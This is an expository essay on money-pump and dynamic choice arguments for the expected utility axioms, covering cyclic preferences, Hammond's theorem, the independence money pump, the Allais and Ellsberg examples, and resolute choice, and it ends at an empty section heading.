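# Money-pump and dynamic choice arguments for the expected utility axioms

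## The axioms and the money pump against cyclic preferences

Expected utility theory is the standard formal account of rational choice under uncertainty. It concerns preferences over prospects. A prospect is a probability distribution over final outcomes, and a final outcome is a description of the world that leaves out nothing the agent cares about. A sure outcome is the limiting case, with all the probability on one outcome. According to the theory, a rational agent ranks prospects by expected utility: some function u assigns a number to every outcome, and the agent finds prospect X at least as preferable as prospect Y exactly when

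Σ u(o) · p_X(o) ≥ Σ u(o) · p_Y(o),

where p_X(o) is the probability of outcome o in X and the sums run over all outcomes.

Why should anyone's preferences fit that formula? The usual answer derives it from four simpler conditions, the axioms. Write X ≿ Y for "X is at least as preferred as Y", X ≻ Y for strict preference (X ≿ Y but not Y ≿ X), X ∼ Y for indifference (X ≿ Y and Y ≿ X), and XpZ for a lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a short book in defence of all four, states them like this:

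- *Completeness*: for any two prospects, at least one is at least as preferred as the other. X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X.
- *Transitivity*: if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z.
- *Independence*: mixing two prospects with the same chance of a third preserves a strict preference between them. If X ≻ Y, then XpZ ≻ YpZ, for every p strictly between 0 and 1.
- *Continuity*: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture of them is worse. There are p and q strictly between 0 and 1 such that XpZ ≻ Y ≻ XqZ.

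For prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if they rank prospects by expected utility, for some utility function u. A defender of the theory can therefore argue for each axiom separately, though refuting any one of them is enough for a critic.

Money-pump arguments are one way to defend the axioms. A money pump is a sequence of offers, known in advance, in which an agent pays for something they could have kept for free. The arguer takes preferences that break an axiom, builds a sequence in which those preferences lead the agent to pay, and concludes that the preferences are irrational. The oldest of these arguments targets cycles of strict preferences, the crudest failure of transitivity.

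### The professor and the department head

The first example comes from Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value*, who were looking for purely formal criteria of rational choice. Their Mr. S. is considering three posts:

- A: a full professorship at $5,000
- B: an associate professorship at $5,500
- C: an assistant professorship at $6,000

He prefers A to B and B to C because each time the better title costs him only a little salary. But he prefers C to A because the difference in salary is large enough to outweigh the better title. His preferences are therefore cyclic: A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A.

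The department head hears of this. In the dialogue, which Levy (2014) reprints in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, Mr. S. pays him $25 to move from C to B and another $25 to move from B to A. The head then remembers that Mr. S. prefers C to A, and offers to arrange that move too.

A sane person can easily come to have cyclic preferences like Mr. S.'s by comparing options in several respects and preferring whichever wins in more of them. *Money Pump with Foresight* (Rabinowicz 2000) gives an example with a hundred options and a hundred respects, in which each option beats the one before it in ninety-nine respects, and the first beats the last in ninety-nine as well. The claim that cyclic preferences are irrational therefore needs an argument.

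It is unclear whether Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) meant their example of Mr. S. as a money-pump argument. They credited the example to Norman Dalkey, and the name "money pump" appeared only in 1965, in a survey by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips. Gustafsson doubts that the example was about exploitation. He reads it as showing that Mr. S. would regret choosing any of the three posts, since he prefers some other post to each of them. Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, likewise takes the bribes to illustrate an inconsistency that exists with or without them.

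In 2013 Gustafsson proposed dropping the sequence of trades and offering A, B and C to Mr. S. all at once, since whichever he picks, he prefers another. Levy noticed that this argument assumes preferences between pairs settle what to choose from three. He borrows John Broome's character Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to Rome. Staying at home looks cowardly to Maurice when he could go mountaineering, so if he is offered all three, he can happily pick Rome. The sequential pump avoids this problem because each choice is between two options. As Rabinowicz points out, even an agent who could choose contentedly from all three is never offered them together.

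### Why foresight stops the standard pump

The later literature uses a tidier sequence. Mr. S. starts with A. The head offers him C in exchange for A. If he accepts, the head offers B for C, and if he accepts again, A− for B. Here A− is a *souring* of A, meaning the same post made certainly worse in one respect he cares about, for instance by a small fee. If the fee is small enough, Mr. S. still prefers A− to B. The argument assumes that some fee is small enough, which is a mild assumption because anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin. This assumption answers the reply that Mr. S. might never pay for anything.

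A decision tree is a diagram of such a sequence, with a branching point, or node, for each choice and chance event and outcomes at the ends. This tree has three choice nodes in a row, and a refusal at any of them ends the sequence.

A *myopic* chooser makes each choice as if it were the last. He starts with post A and prefers C to A, B to C and A− to B, so he accepts three swaps and ends with A−, which is the same post minus what he paid.

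In 1986 Frederic Schick made the obvious objection that someone who sees where the trades are heading can decline them; he "need not act as if he wore blinders". The defender of the pump cannot answer that Mr. S. doesn't know what is coming, because losing money to someone better informed is no sign of irrationality. For the test to be fair, he must be able to see the whole decision tree.

*Sophisticated* choice makes the objection precise. A sophisticated chooser uses backward induction. He predicts what he would do at later nodes and treats those predictions as fixed when he chooses at earlier ones. At the third node, Mr. S. would take A− over B. At the second node, accepting B would therefore leave him with A−, while refusing would leave him with C. He prefers C to A−, so he would refuse. At the first node, accepting gets him C and refusing leaves him with A. He prefers C to A, so he accepts.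 He makes only this one trade, and the head collects no fee.

This holds for any pump of this shape, because refusing the first offer guarantees that the chooser keeps what he started with. A chooser who correctly foresees the end of the sequence will enter it only if he prefers that end to what he already has.

### An exploiter who asks again

The escape depends on refusals being final, but Rabinowicz noticed in 1997 that the exploiter can keep making offers after a refusal. Suppose the head makes exactly three offers and repeats any offer that Mr. S. turns down. The head offers C whenever Mr. S. holds A, B whenever he holds C, and A− whenever he holds B.

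Mr. S. accepts the last offer whatever he holds, because each trade gives him something he prefers. He knows this at the second offer. If he holds C at that point, accepting leads through B to A−, while refusing leads to B. He prefers A−, so he accepts. If he holds A, accepting leads through C to B, while refusing leads to C, and again he accepts. At the first offer, he is therefore choosing between A− if he accepts and B if he refuses. He accepts all three offers and ends with A−, as he foresaw. Refusing the first offer no longer lets him keep A, because he would accept the next two and end one trade earlier in the same cycle. Rabinowicz proves that this result holds for cycles and sequences of any finite length.

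The argument's weak point is its prediction about what happens after a refusal. If accepting is rational, refusing is irrational, and a man who has just acted irrationally has some reason to doubt that his next choice will be rational. Gustafsson shows how this can block the pump. Suppose Mr. S. expects that if he accepted the first trade, he would irrationally refuse the other two and be left with C, but that if he refused it, he would choose rationally and get B. He prefers B to C, so refusing is rational and accepting is irrational. He therefore expects to choose irrationally only after an irrational move, so his expectations are consistent and he avoids being pumped.

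Rabinowicz had partly anticipated the worry. He suggested that in a short sequence, someone firmly committed to backward induction can dismiss a past deviation as an isolated slip. Dougherty replied in *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014) that this protects the argument only for agents who are firmly confident in themselves, since one mistake may be enough to shake the confidence of others.

Dougherty's own solution avoids backward induction. His agent, Jones, has cyclic preferences over ice cream flavours and starts with a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate. A vendor offers her strawberry for vanilla plus a small payment, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate. Because she starts with a pint of each flavour, she can make each trade, and prefers to, whatever she does about the others. If she makes all three, she has the same three pints and less money. The construction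 is neat, but Dougherty admits that it is narrow. It works only if the goods come in units, her preferences between flavours don't change with how much she already has, and making one trade doesn't cause her to behave differently at the next.

### The Upfront Money Pump

A better repair came from Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. They reverse the order of the offers and let acceptance, instead of refusal, end the sequence. Mr. S. holds A throughout, until he accepts something:

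1. At node 1 the head offers A− for A. Mr. S. can hand over the fee and get nothing for it.
2. If he refuses, the head offers B for A at node 2.
3. If he refuses again, the head offers C for A at node 3. A third refusal leaves him with A.

Accepting the first offer seems absurd, but Mr. S. would do so if he reasoned backwards from the last node. At node 3 he would take C, since he prefers it to A. At node 2, refusing therefore leads to C and accepting gives him B, which he prefers, so he would accept. At node 1, refusing then leads to B and accepting gives him A−, which he prefers to B. So he pays the fee, although three refusals would have left him with A and all his money.

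The advantage over repeated offers is that every move backward induction recommends here also ends the sequence. (Such decision problems are called "BI-terminating".) A proof can therefore avoid assumptions about what Mr. S. would do after an irrational choice. It needs to assume only that, at nodes he can reach without choosing irrationally, he remains rational and trusts himself to be rational at other such nodes.

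The proof is by contradiction. Suppose first that he could reach all three nodes without an irrational choice. Then at node 2 he expects to act rationally at node 3 and take C. But he prefers B to C, so refusing B to reach node 3 is irrational, which contradicts the supposition. Now suppose that he could reach node 2 without an irrational choice. Then he is still rational there, and by the first step he would take B. At node 1 he foresees that refusing the first offer leads to B, which he likes less than A−. Refusing is therefore irrational, which contradicts the second supposition. So rationality requires him to accept the first offer and pay.

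The fee can also be large. If each preference in the cycle holds despite a one-cent difference in price, the head can extend the sequence of offers. He first asks for $1,000,000.02 to let Mr. S. keep A. He then offers B, then C, then A again, and so on around the cycle, lowering the charge by one cent each time until he offers C for one cent. The full sequence has about a hundred million offers, but Mr. S. pays at the first.

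Arif Ahmed has proposed that the agent can avoid the money pump through self-regulation, which means refusing, where he can, any move that might end in a prospect he would not pick from everything available at the start. Mr. S. would not pick A− with A on the menu, so he refuses it. Gustafsson replies that the proof still applies to Mr. S., who prefers A− to B and has the same grounds as before for expecting B. Gustafsson also builds a variant with lotteries. At its first node, the agent would not have picked either of the prospects effectively open to him from the full menu, so self-regulation gives him no reason to refuse.

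### What the argument assumes

The pump shows that Mr. S. pays. Getting from there to "his preferences are irrational" takes several premises, which Gustafsson sets out:

- Rational agents use backward induction, at least at nodes they can reach without irrational choices.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could keep for free.
- Strict preferences have some margin, so that a small enough fee leaves them standing.
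- What it is rational to choose at a node depends only on what the agent can still reach from it. This is *separability*, and agents who stick to an earlier plan against their present preference reject it.
- The sequence of offers is possible for the preferences in question.
- If a combination of preferences forces an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in one possible situation, it is irrational in every situation.

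The argument depends heavily on the last premise. Gustafsson thinks there is no such thing as rational luck, so whether Mr. S. is rational cannot depend on whether he happens to meet a crooked department head. If that is right, it doesn't matter that money pumps are rare, or that cyclic preferences might benefit someone on balance. But a reader who thinks preferences are rational when they serve the agent well in the agent's actual life will reject the premise, however the decision tree is redesigned.

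A money pump can be impossible to set up when an outcome's description includes its alternatives. For example, nobody can choose between mountaineering and staying-at-home-when-the-only-alternative-is-Rome. Gustafsson therefore describes outcomes by differences that a rational agent may care about. Maurice cares whether he is a coward, and cowardice can be part of an outcome in any decision tree. Without some limit of this kind, we could explain away every apparent cycle by describing outcomes more finely, and the ban on cyclic preferences would rule nothing out.

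Rabinowicz accepted that cyclic preferences are exploitable but denied that this alone makes them irrational. He argued that we should also ask whether an attitude is well grounded, and that a cycle might be if it comes from weighing several real considerations. He compares the agent over time to a couple with shared assets. The wife prefers y to x and x to z, the husband prefers z to y, and a trader can pump the household although neither spouse has cyclic preferences or does anything irrational. Gustafsson has a good answer to this kind of comparison, which is that spouses can lose money together because they want different things, whereas Mr. S. has exactly the same preferences at node 1 and node 3. The same fact answers the complaint that A was never really available at node 1 because Mr. S. couldn't make his later self turn down B. He couldn't do so because of his own cyclic preferences.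 Rabinowicz's point about grounds is harder to dismiss, and he and Gustafsson left the question of irrationality for another paper when they wrote together.

### From cycles to transitivity

The Upfront pump extends to a cycle of any length with one more offer for each extra option. Transitivity demands more than the absence of such cycles, however. Take someone who cares only about the taste of coffee. They cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but they can tell one from three and prefer three. They are indifferent between neighbours and not between the ends. That breaks transitivity without any cycle of strict preference, and the pump has nothing to grip: it needs a strict preference at every step. (Failures of transitivity in which the agent neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them fall to the separate argument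 for completeness.)

One remedy is to add small fees that turn indifference into strict preference. The first fee is for the cup with three lumps, and it is small enough that the agent still prefers that cup to one lump. Since the agent was indifferent between two lumps and three, they now prefer two lumps to three-with-a-fee. The next fee is for the cup with two lumps, and it is even smaller, so that the agent still prefers that cup to three-with-a-fee. Since the agent was indifferent between one lump and two, they now prefer one lump to two-with-a-fee. The agent therefore strictly prefers one lump to two-with-a-fee, two-with-a-fee to three-with-a-fee, and three-with-a-fee to one lump, and the Upfront pump applies to this cycle.

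The argument infers that someone who is indifferent between X and Y prefers X to Y with a fee, and this inference is itself an instance of transitivity. Someone may be indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and still be indifferent if the Boston trip costs a dollar. A critic of transitivity will reject the inference in such cases, so the argument assumes part of what it must prove. Gustafsson concedes this, but replies that an indifference that remains when a fee is added behaves like a preferential gap, so his money pump for gaps applies.

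His other route uses gambles. Let E1, E2 and E3 be three events, each with positive probability, exactly one of which will happen.

| | E1 | E2 | E3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |
| Gamble 2 | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| Gamble 3 | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |

If E1 happens, the agent prefers the cup from gamble 1 to the cup from gamble 2; in the other two events, they are indifferent between the cups. Gamble 1 is therefore never worse and sometimes better, so the agent should prefer it. By the same reasoning, they should prefer gamble 2 to gamble 3, and gamble 3 to gamble 1. These strict preferences form a cycle, which follows from a dominance principle that places no condition on chains of preference. The Austin and Boston case is not a counterexample to this principle.

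Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, raised two difficulties for an earlier version of this argument. The agent may privately assign one of the events zero probability, which breaks the cycle. And preferences may vary with the event. Mongin imagines a climber who can't yet know how fit he will be next year. He would find all three of his possible climbs equally dull in excellent shape and equally horrendous in poor shape, and he cares which one he gets only if his fitness is in between. If the events are the states of his fitness, only one strict preference between gambles survives, and there is no cycle. The obvious fix is to use the colours on a roulette wheel as the events, but Mongin objects that the climber would still be uncertain about his fitness whichever colour came up. Gustafsson's later formulation seems to weaken this objection, since each event can yield a prospect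 that includes that uncertainty. The difficulty remains for an agent who cares about the colours themselves. For most people's preferences about coffee, the argument from gambles seems stronger, but it requires a dominance principle that a critic of independence may want to examine.

### Infinitely many offers

The last objection is that money-pump arguments prove too much, because they also apply to an agent who prefers more money to less, and there is nothing wrong with that preference. Suppose an exploiter makes this agent an endless series of offers. Each one adds to the agent's holdings, from A to A+, then to A++, and so on. The agent may stop at any point and keep the gains, but if it accepts every offer, it must return all the gains and pay a fee, which leaves it with A−. At each step accepting looks better than stopping, so the agent's preference for more money can lead it to accept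 every offer and lose money.

Gustafsson answers that rationality cannot require accepting every offer. If it did, an agent with foresight would know at the first offer that accepting leads to A− and refusing leaves A, so the agent should refuse. The same reasoning shows that accepting every offer is not even permissible, given a version of backward induction that rules out an option if permissible later choices might lead from it to something worse than anything the alternative might lead to.

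What the agent should do instead is less clear, and Gustafsson only sketches an answer, which is to keep A. Any plan to stop after some particular number of gains is arbitrary, and on reaching that number the agent would see no reason to stop there. But keeping A means passing up A+, which was available, and stopping at any other point also means passing up a further gain. So expected utility maximisers, too, must sometimes forgo a sure gain. Gustafsson accepts this, and charges agents with irrationality only if they pay an exploiter when they could have kept what they had. This narrower charge leaves him unable to use some otherwise useful pumps. In one devised by John Cantwell, an agent with cyclic preferences always pays for something that was available for free, whatever he does. But the agent may prefer what he pays for to what he started with, so Cantwell's pump does not show that he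 is irrational under the narrower charge.

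## Two routes to independence: Hammond's theorem and the independence money pump

In an example from Gustafsson, a gambler prefers $1M for sure to a 1/2 chance of $3M, because she doesn't want to risk going home with nothing. She also prefers a 1/3 chance of $3M to a 2/3 chance of $1M, because she may go home with nothing whichever she picks, so she goes for the bigger prize. Plenty of sensible people would choose the same way, but these preferences violate independence.

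Let A be the sure $1M, B the 1/2 chance of $3M and C nothing, and set p at 2/3. Then ApC is a 2/3 chance of $1M, and BpC is a 2/3 chance of playing B, or a 1/3 chance of $3M. The gambler has A ≻ B but BpC ≻ ApC, which independence forbids. Her preferences contain no cycle, so the pump that worked on Mr. S. doesn't work on her, and a defender of the axiom needs a different argument.

### Hammond's theorem

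The economist Peter Hammond, in *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, restates an argument he first published in 1988, which has no exploiter and no fee. It rests on three premises:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the agent has at least one acceptable move at every choice node of every finite decision tree.
- *Consistency*: the acceptable moves at a node are the same whether the node sits inside a larger tree or starts a tree of its own. This is separability under another name.
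- *Consequentialism*: the prospects that acceptable behaviour can lead to depend only on which prospects the tree makes available, and not on its shape.

Now take any prospects X, Y and Z and any probability p strictly between 0 and 1, and compare two trees.

1. *Chance first.* With probability p, the agent reaches a node where they choose between X and Y. Otherwise they get Z.
2. *Choice first.* The agent chooses between XpZ and YpZ, and chance does the rest.

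Suppose the agent prefers X to Y, and so would take X when facing that choice on its own. By consistency, they also take X when the choice comes up inside the chance-first tree, so acceptable behaviour in that tree leads to XpZ and never to YpZ. The choice-first tree makes the same prospects available, so by consequentialism, acceptable behaviour there must also lead to XpZ and never to YpZ. The agent therefore prefers XpZ to YpZ, as independence requires. If the agent is indifferent between X and Y, both moves are acceptable in both trees. Therefore, X ≿ Y if and only if XpZ ≿ YpZ.

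The gambler can't satisfy all three premises, because she takes the $1M if she chooses after the chance event but takes the long shot at $3M if she has to choose before it.

Transitivity follows from the same premises. Let X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, and suppose all three options are available. In a tree that puts Y and Z behind the same first move, any behaviour that ends in Z passes through a node where the agent chooses between Y and Z. Y is acceptable at that node, so if acceptable behaviour can end in Z, it can also end in Y. A tree that puts X and Y behind the same first move shows in the same way that if acceptable behaviour can end in Y, it can also end in X. Acceptable behaviour must end in one of the three options, so X is an acceptable result. In a third tree, which puts X and Z behind the same first move, acceptable behaviour can end in X only if X is acceptable in the choice between X and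 Z, so X ≿ Z.

The full conclusion is that acceptable behaviour always maximises a complete and transitive preference ordering that satisfies independence. Completeness follows almost immediately, since the agent must find at least one option in every pair acceptable. Conversely, any such ordering generates behaviour that meets the premises.

These conditions do not yet imply expected utility maximisation. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, describes an agent who always minimises the probability of the worst outcome and considers the probability of the best one only to break ties. This agent satisfies all the conditions so far, yet no single utility function represents their preferences. To exclude such agents, Hammond adds a continuity condition, which requires behaviour to vary continuously with the probabilities in the tree. An agent who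 also meets this condition maximises expected utility.

The premises apply only to trees in which every chance branch has positive probability. If p could be 0, XpZ and YpZ would both be Z, and the equivalence above would make the agent indifferent between any X and Y. So Hammond excludes branches with probability zero. The exclusion matters little for a single decision maker, but game theorists need to know how players would respond to moves that have probability zero in equilibrium, so he extends the theory to infinitesimal probabilities.

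Consequentialism is much stronger than the truism that we should judge acts by their consequences, because it also denies any role to the order of choice and chance. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, defends his approach by arguing that under the main alternatives to expected utility, people risk revising their plans "even though nothing unforeseen has happened". The gambler, for example, wants to hold out for the $3M but takes the $1M once the chance event has gone her way, although she always knew it might. But in *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games*, Hammond concedes that his arguments "do not really justify" expected utility maximisation, and says that they challenge critics to explain how to choose in sequence. Edward McClennen, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), and Mark Machina have each offered such an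 explanation, and both reject separability.

The 2022 paper restates the idea in terms of regret, using a story that the statistician Leonard Savage told after finding that his own preferences violated independence. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is inclined to add a radio, which would bring the total to $2,228.41, because the extra looks small next to the price of the car. Then he asks himself whether he would pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car. He realizes that he wouldn't, and that his inclination to add it was a mistake.

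Hammond means mistakes of this kind, which the agent could have foreseen. Losing a lottery that was worth entering doesn't count. Nor does the unpleasant feeling of wondering what might have been, which belongs in the description of the outcome. He calls preferences between pairs of prospects *prerational* if some rule of behaviour, covering every finite tree, would always avoid predictably regrettable results. Preferences are prerational exactly when they are complete and transitive and satisfy both independence and a version of Savage's sure-thing principle. According to that principle, if two options have the same result in some event, that result makes no difference to the choice between them. "Regret" is a more appealing word than "consequentialism", but in the formal definition what is regrettable still depends only on what is available, and not on the shape of the tree. The definition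 therefore gives critics who think the shape could matter no new reason to change their minds.

### Paying to avoid an offer

Gustafsson tries to supply such a reason with his Independence Money Pump, in which the gambler's preferences cost her money. She starts with a ticket for BpC. If an event E with probability 2/3 occurs, the ticket gives her B, a fair coin toss for $3M. If E doesn't occur, she gets nothing. She knows in advance what the exploiter will do:

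1. At node 1, before E is settled, he offers to leave her alone for a fee, say $100. If she pays, she keeps her ticket and he makes no more offers.
2. If she refuses and E occurs, he offers her $1M in exchange for the coin toss.

Suppose she reasons backwards. At the later node she would take the $1M, since she prefers A to B. So refusing to pay at node 1 in effect gives her ApC, a 2/3 chance of $1M. Paying gives her BpC, a 1/3 chance of $3M, minus the $100 fee. She prefers BpC to ApC by some margin, so she pays if the fee is small enough.

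| | E and heads (1/3) | E and tails (1/3) | Not E (1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay at node 1 | $3M − $100 | −$100 | −$100 |
| Refuse, then keep the coin toss | $3M | $0 | $0 |
| Refuse, then take the $1M | $1M | $1M | $0 |

She could have kept the coin toss without paying and been $100 better off whatever happened. Instead, she has paid to avoid a future offer of a million dollars. Someone who preferred A to B and satisfied independence would welcome that offer from the start and have no reason to pay.

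Paying leaves her with no further choices, so the argument doesn't need her to trust her own rationality after an irrational move. Like Hammond, Gustafsson assumes separability, which here means that only the $1M and the coin toss matter at the later node. But where Hammond also assumes that the shape of the tree is irrelevant, Gustafsson relies on backward induction and on the claim that it is irrational to pay for what one could keep for free. For anyone who accepts separability, Gustafsson's assumptions seem easier to defend than Hammond's.

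### From the weak version to the axiom

The pump works only against outright reversals like the gambler's. It therefore supports what Gustafsson calls the weak version of independence: if A ≻ B, then it is not the case that BpC ≻ ApC. Expected utility theory uses the strong version: if A ≻ B, then ApC ≻ BpC. An agent who prefers A to B satisfies the weak version but violates the strong one if she is indifferent between the mixtures, or if she neither prefers one mixture to the other nor is indifferent between them. Completeness, if accepted, rules out the second case.

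The pump needs an extra step if the gambler prefers the sure $1M to the coin toss but is indifferent between a 2/3 chance of $1M and a 1/3 chance of $3M. We can reduce the $1M by little enough that she still prefers the sure sum, say $999,000, to the coin toss. A 2/3 chance of $999,000 is worse than a 2/3 chance of $1M and so, by transitivity, worse than a 1/3 chance of $3M. Now she has an outright reversal, with $999,000 in place of $1M, and the pump applies.

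So the full axiom needs completeness, transitivity and the dominance principle that making one possible result of a lottery worse makes the lottery worse. Few critics of independence would want to deny this principle, although it is a special case of independence and assuming it looks circular. Gustafsson (2020) notes in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* that even Lara Buchak, who defends risk-averse preferences that violate independence, accepts a stronger dominance principle.

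### Allais and Ellsberg

The two most famous objections to independence are each based on a set of preferences that many people have and that seem reasonable. Maurice Allais published the first in 1953.

| | 1% | 10% | 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| Gamble 3 | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $5M | $0 |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3. Yet within each pair, both gambles have the same payoff in the 89% column. Without that column, each pair is a choice between $1M for sure and a 10/11 chance of $5M. If we set u($0) = 0, preferring gamble 1 to gamble 2 implies 0.11·u($1M) > 0.10·u($5M), and preferring gamble 4 to gamble 3 implies the opposite.

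As Gustafsson points out, these preferences violate the strong version of independence only if the agent also prefers $1M for sure to the 10/11 chance of $5M, or the reverse. An agent who is indifferent between the two violates only the equivalence that Hammond derived.

Gustafsson builds on an argument by Howard Raiffa to give another pump that works in either case. A fair coin decides whether the agent gets gamble 3 (heads) or gamble 2 (tails). After the toss, an exploiter will offer to replace gamble 3 with gamble 4, or gamble 2 with gamble 1, for $2. The agent would accept either offer. But a coin toss between gambles 4 and 1 gives the same odds as one between gambles 3 and 2, with a 5% chance of $5M, a 50% chance of $1M and a 45% chance of nothing. The agent would therefore pay $2 for the odds they already had before the toss. Knowing this, they will pay $1 before the toss to stop the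 exploiter from making the later offer, though they could have refused every offer and paid nothing.

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example uses an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown ratio. Someone draws one ball at random.

| | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Gamble 3 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

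Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2 and gamble 4 to gamble 3, each time choosing the gamble whose odds they know. Again, one column is the same within each pair, here the yellow one. Preferring gamble 1 suggests that red is more probable than black, and preferring gamble 4 suggests the reverse. The pump for Allais preferences also covers these preferences, but to apply it Gustafsson writes p for the unknown probability of drawing red or black. Someone who thinks a single probability can't capture this kind of uncertainty may object to this step.

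### A pump against ambiguity aversion

Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, avoid this objection by assigning no probabilities and reasoning only about preferences between bets. Given a fair coin and an urn of red and black balls in an unknown ratio, an ambiguity-averse agent would rather bet on heads than on red, and on tails than on black, when each bet has a $100 prize.

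Now suppose the agent will learn whether the coin and the ball *match*, where heads with red and tails with black count as matches.

- If they match, a bet on heads wins exactly when a bet on red does, and a bet on tails wins exactly when a bet on black does. The agent becomes indifferent within each pair.
- If they don't match, heads wins exactly when black does, and red wins exactly when tails does. Comparing heads with red is now the same as comparing black with tails. If the agent finds red at least as good as heads, their preference for heads over red has gone. If they still prefer heads to red, they must also prefer black to tails, so their preference for tails over black has gone.

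Either way, for one of the two pairs, the agent now prefers the bet with known odds but can foresee that, whatever they learn, they will find the ambiguous bet at least as good.

Suppose that pair is heads and red. The agent holds a bet on heads, minus $1. An exploiter offers to go away for another $1. If the agent refuses, they learn whether the coin and the ball match, and the exploiter then offers to swap their bet for a bet on red with nothing deducted. Whatever they learn, they find red at least as good as heads, and so better than heads minus $1, and they swap. So if they refuse the first offer, they end up with red. If the fees are small enough, the agent prefers heads minus $2 to red, so they pay the exploiter to go away, although they could have kept heads minus $1 by refusing both offers.

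The crucial assumption is that once an agent learns that some states don't obtain, those states no longer affect their preferences. This assumption concerns preferences after learning, so it differs from the sure-thing principle, and many theories that reject that principle can accept it. Earlier arguments needed more assumptions. Teddy Seidenfeld's 1988 argument required a strong form of backward induction, and a 2009 argument by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein applied to agents who ignore how they will choose later.

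There are still ways to avoid this conclusion. An agent who uses ambiguity only to break exact ties won't pay a fee to avoid it, and Elga and Gustafsson don't count such an agent as ambiguity-sensitive. The proof assumes complete preferences, so it doesn't apply to theories on which ambiguity leaves some bets incomparable. It also assumes separability, which most defenders of ambiguity aversion will probably want to reject.

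### Continuity

Neither route supports continuity as well as it supports independence. Hammond has to add continuity as a separate condition, and Gustafsson finds only what he calls "almost a money-pump argument" for it. His example is someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but won't accept any risk of death at all for the second bar. This person also prefers two bars minus some small fee to one bar, so they will pay that fee to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk of death from a prospect of two bars. They will pay the same fee however small the risk is, whereas an expected utility maximiser would stop paying once it was small enough. Gustafsson also considers the opposite case, an agent who pays a fixed amount for any chance of some wonderful prize, however remote. In both cases the exploiter collects a fixed fee for almost nothing. But the agent still gets something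 they couldn't have kept for free, so Gustafsson needs a further principle, that it is irrational to be even arbitrarily close to exploitable in this way. He finds the principle compelling, but grants that it may be less plausible than the ban on outright exploitation. Someone who cares about even the smallest risks can reply that the fee bought something they value.

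## Resolute choice: keeping to a plan one would otherwise drop

The gambler who prefers a sure $1M to a coin toss for $3M pays $100 to keep the exploiter away, because she predicts that she would accept his later offer. Suppose she instead refuses to pay, plans to keep the coin toss if she gets that far, and then keeps it. She gets the prospect she wanted at the start without paying anything. This is *resolute* choice, which means carrying out a plan one has adopted even where one would have chosen otherwise without it. If rational agents can choose this way, the money pumps against cyclic preferences and against violations of independence both fail.

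### Four conditions and three choosers

McClennen (1990) set out to find what arguments like Hammond's assume. He splits the assumptions into conditions on how an agent evaluates plans, where a plan specifies a choice at every node the agent might reach. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, sets out four main ones:

- *Simple reduction*: if a single choice at the start settles everything, the agent ranks plans exactly as they rank the prospects those plans lead to.
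- *Normal-form/extensive-form coincidence*: a plan that the agent must carry out step by step is acceptable exactly when it would be acceptable if one choice at the start carried it all out automatically.
- *Dynamic consistency*: at any node that an acceptable plan can lead to, the acceptable ways of going on are exactly the continuations of plans that were acceptable at the start.
- *Separability*: what is acceptable at a node inside a tree is what would be acceptable if the agent met the same options in a new tree starting there.

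The gambler's case shows how these conditions yield independence. In a fresh choice between the $1M and the coin toss, she takes the $1M. Separability requires her to take it also when the choice comes up after event E. Dynamic consistency then rules out a plan to keep the toss, so the acceptable plan is to take the $1M. Coincidence requires that this plan also be the only acceptable one if she must commit herself in a single choice. Simple reduction then requires her to prefer a 2/3 chance of $1M to a 1/3 chance of $3M. She prefers the 1/3 chance of $3M, so she must violate at least one of the conditions. McClennen also recovers the ordering axiom (completeness and transitivity) from conditions of this kind.

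| Chooser | What she does | What she gets | Condition she gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Refuses to pay, then takes the $1M if E occurs | 2/3 chance of $1M | Dynamic consistency |
| Sophisticated | Pays $100 | 1/3 chance of $3M, minus $100 | Coincidence |
| Resolute | Refuses to pay, then keeps the coin toss | 1/3 chance of $3M | Separability |

The sophisticated chooser never abandons a plan, but she rejects one here that she would gladly have committed to in a single choice. None of the three gives up simple reduction. Someone could, by caring about the stages of a lottery as well as its final odds, but as Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, points out, that makes decision trees awkward to calculate with. (She also defines dynamic consistency as choosing in a tree what one would choose in its one-shot equivalent. That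 is closer to McClennen's coincidence condition, so on her definition it is the sophisticated chooser who may be inconsistent.)

### What resoluteness saves

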